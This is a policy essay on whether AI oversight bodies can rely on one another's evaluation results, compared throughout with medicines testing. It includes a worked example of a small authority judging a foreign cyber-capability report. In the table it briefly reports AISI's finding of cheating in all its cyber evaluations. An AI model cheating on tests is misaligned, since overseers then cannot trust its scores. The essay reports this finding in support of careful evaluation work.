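Two vials from the same batch of vaccine should behave alike in Oslo and Vienna, but an AI model's score depends much more on how the evaluator runs the test. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that AISI and Irregular each ran on some of their own private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Both found that newer models made better use of the extra tokens or turns than older ones. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised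 the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Two bodies with different tasks and different limits reached the same general conclusion, which is encouraging for sharing results. However, they planned the study together and compared a trend, not scores for one model on the same tasks, so their agreement does not prove that either body's score could replace the other's.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sensibly recommends that evaluators always mark answers in the same way. They may need to prompt each model differently to see what it can do, but they should record every change. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test agents and safeguards, so it leaves out much of what a regulator most wants to know.

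Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for one authority to recognise another's results. If the questions become public, companies may train models on them, which would make the scores much less informative. Canada's institute recommends sharing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that would spoil the test or help an attacker. The receiving authority then cannot check the tasks itself. Medicines laboratories have less of this problem, because publishing a test does not improve a tablet's results.

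Open-weight models are well suited to testing how far institutes agree, because any number of institutes can download identical copies. CAISI has evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and AISI has tested the same model's cyber skills, finding them similar to those of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. An organiser could give every institute the same tasks, budget and tools and compare their scores, as in a proficiency test. It could then let each institute choose its own prompts and tools and see how much the scores vary. Until someone does this, overseers have good reason to read one another's reports, but not to adopt a duty to recognise one another's results automatically, like the one for vaccine batches.

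### A cyber report reaches a small authority

Imagine an authority with four staff in a small EU state. A foreign institute reports that a new model solved two of 40 difficult hacking tasks, or 5%. The authority has decided in advance to warn hospitals and power companies about any model that can solve 20% of such tasks. Before relying on the report, it needs answers to these questions:

| Subject | What the authority must know | Why it matters |
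|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and date, whether its safeguards were on, and whether local customers get the same one | AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test |
| Tools | Whether the model could run commands, search the internet and keep notes during a long task | A model may fail for lack of a tool that any attacker would have |
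| Effort | The limits on tokens, turns, time and money, the number of attempts, and whether success was still rising at the limit | A score from a short run may be far too low |
| Uncertainty | The number of tasks and repeats, the margin of error, and how the institute dealt with cheating | AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a solved task does not always prove the skill |

Suppose the institute answers that it allowed two million tokens per attempt. Two successes in 40 tasks give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17% for the true success rate. The whole interval is below 20%, so the authority might be tempted to file the report and do nothing.

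But that range accounts only for luck, and the low token budget could matter much more. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with two million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. It also found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from two million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points. On that basis, this model would reach the authority's 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens. The cost would deter few attackers, since AISI's average run cost about $10 even with a limit of 50 million tokens.

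The authority should also ask how many attempts a success takes. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* cites AISI's finding that Mythos completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At a rate of 30%, an attacker who could try ten times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 7%, the chance would be about 50%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the failures, though a well-defended hospital might notice them.

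In this case the authority should treat 5% as a minimum and ask for results at two or three larger budgets. It could reasonably warn the hospitals while it waits, because a warning has little downside and the hospitals should be fixing their weak points anyway. Restricting the model would need stronger evidence, and for general-purpose models that decision is mainly for the AI Office. The French institute similarly advises evaluators with few resources to work out first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with a quick test and go deeper only if the result gives them a reason to.

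The figures for budgets, costs and cheating in this example come from AI evaluations. The authority, its threshold and its report are invented.

### What a small authority should keep

The four staff in the example needed someone who would notice that the report left out the token budget and know why that mattered. They could do this without writing a hacking task or running a model for 50 million tokens. A lawyer with a good checklist could ask about the missing budget, but probably could not judge the answer.

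We can only infer how many experienced evaluators a small authority needs from medicines control, because there are no published results from small AI authorities. Malta's case suggests that one or two might be enough if they spend a few weeks each year working at an institute that runs the tests. They would also need the right to see transcripts of the model's attempts, as a medicines authority needs the raw data behind a disputed result. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out why it succeeded or failed, so even checking someone else's work takes time.

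Some tests make more sense for a national authority to run itself. It often has to deal with a product, such as a program that sorts job applications, built on a model that a foreign institute has already tested. The product may use different instructions and data, and the foreign report won't show how the product treats local applicants. Singapore's institute recommends realistic tests of the whole system for this reason.

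A small authority could also test AI safeguards in its own language and share the results. Safeguards varied between languages, and the ten languages in the joint exercise did not include Maltese or Estonian, which a large institute has little reason to add. The Danish laboratory divides work in roughly the same way when it checks a label itself and leaves the chemistry to others.

### Which specialisms have a second provider

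Cyber testing has the best backup because AISI and Irregular have separate sets of tasks and belong to different sectors, so one could probably continue if the other stopped. METR and AISI both test autonomy. AISI has already used METR's software tasks alongside its own cyber tasks, so each has some familiarity with the other's field.

Biological and chemical testing is harder to judge. Several governments work on it, but they keep the most sensitive material secret, so a small authority might not be allowed to use any of them as a backup. Companies and universities work on monitoring and control, as AISI does, but publishing research on the subject does not mean they would test a model for a foreign regulator at short notice. Testing across languages depends heavily on Singapore to lead it.

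Two providers may also both lose access to a closed model if its developer stops cooperating, just as two laboratories may both close in a bad budget year. The AI Office's legal power reduces this risk in the EU, provided the Office can pass on access, or at least detailed results, to national authorities. Institutes do not face this risk with open-weight models they have already downloaded.

A provider that keeps testing but stops sharing its results is of no use to others. In June 2026 Budd (2026), a US senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and Budd's office then called for publication to resume. CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, so any halt may not have covered everything. Still, an authority abroad that relied on CAISI's reports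 would have had no say in any such decision, like the countries that relied on the Danish radiopharmaceutical team.

AI overseers have one advantage over that team's former users, which is that AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and another institute can start using it the same day. The private tasks and the experience of the people who wrote them are harder to replace. An AI institute could prepare a backup much as medicines laboratories do, by leaving a copy of its private tasks with a trusted partner that uses them to test a model once or twice a year. This would expose the tasks to more people, so it would suit two institutes with good security better than a network of 30.
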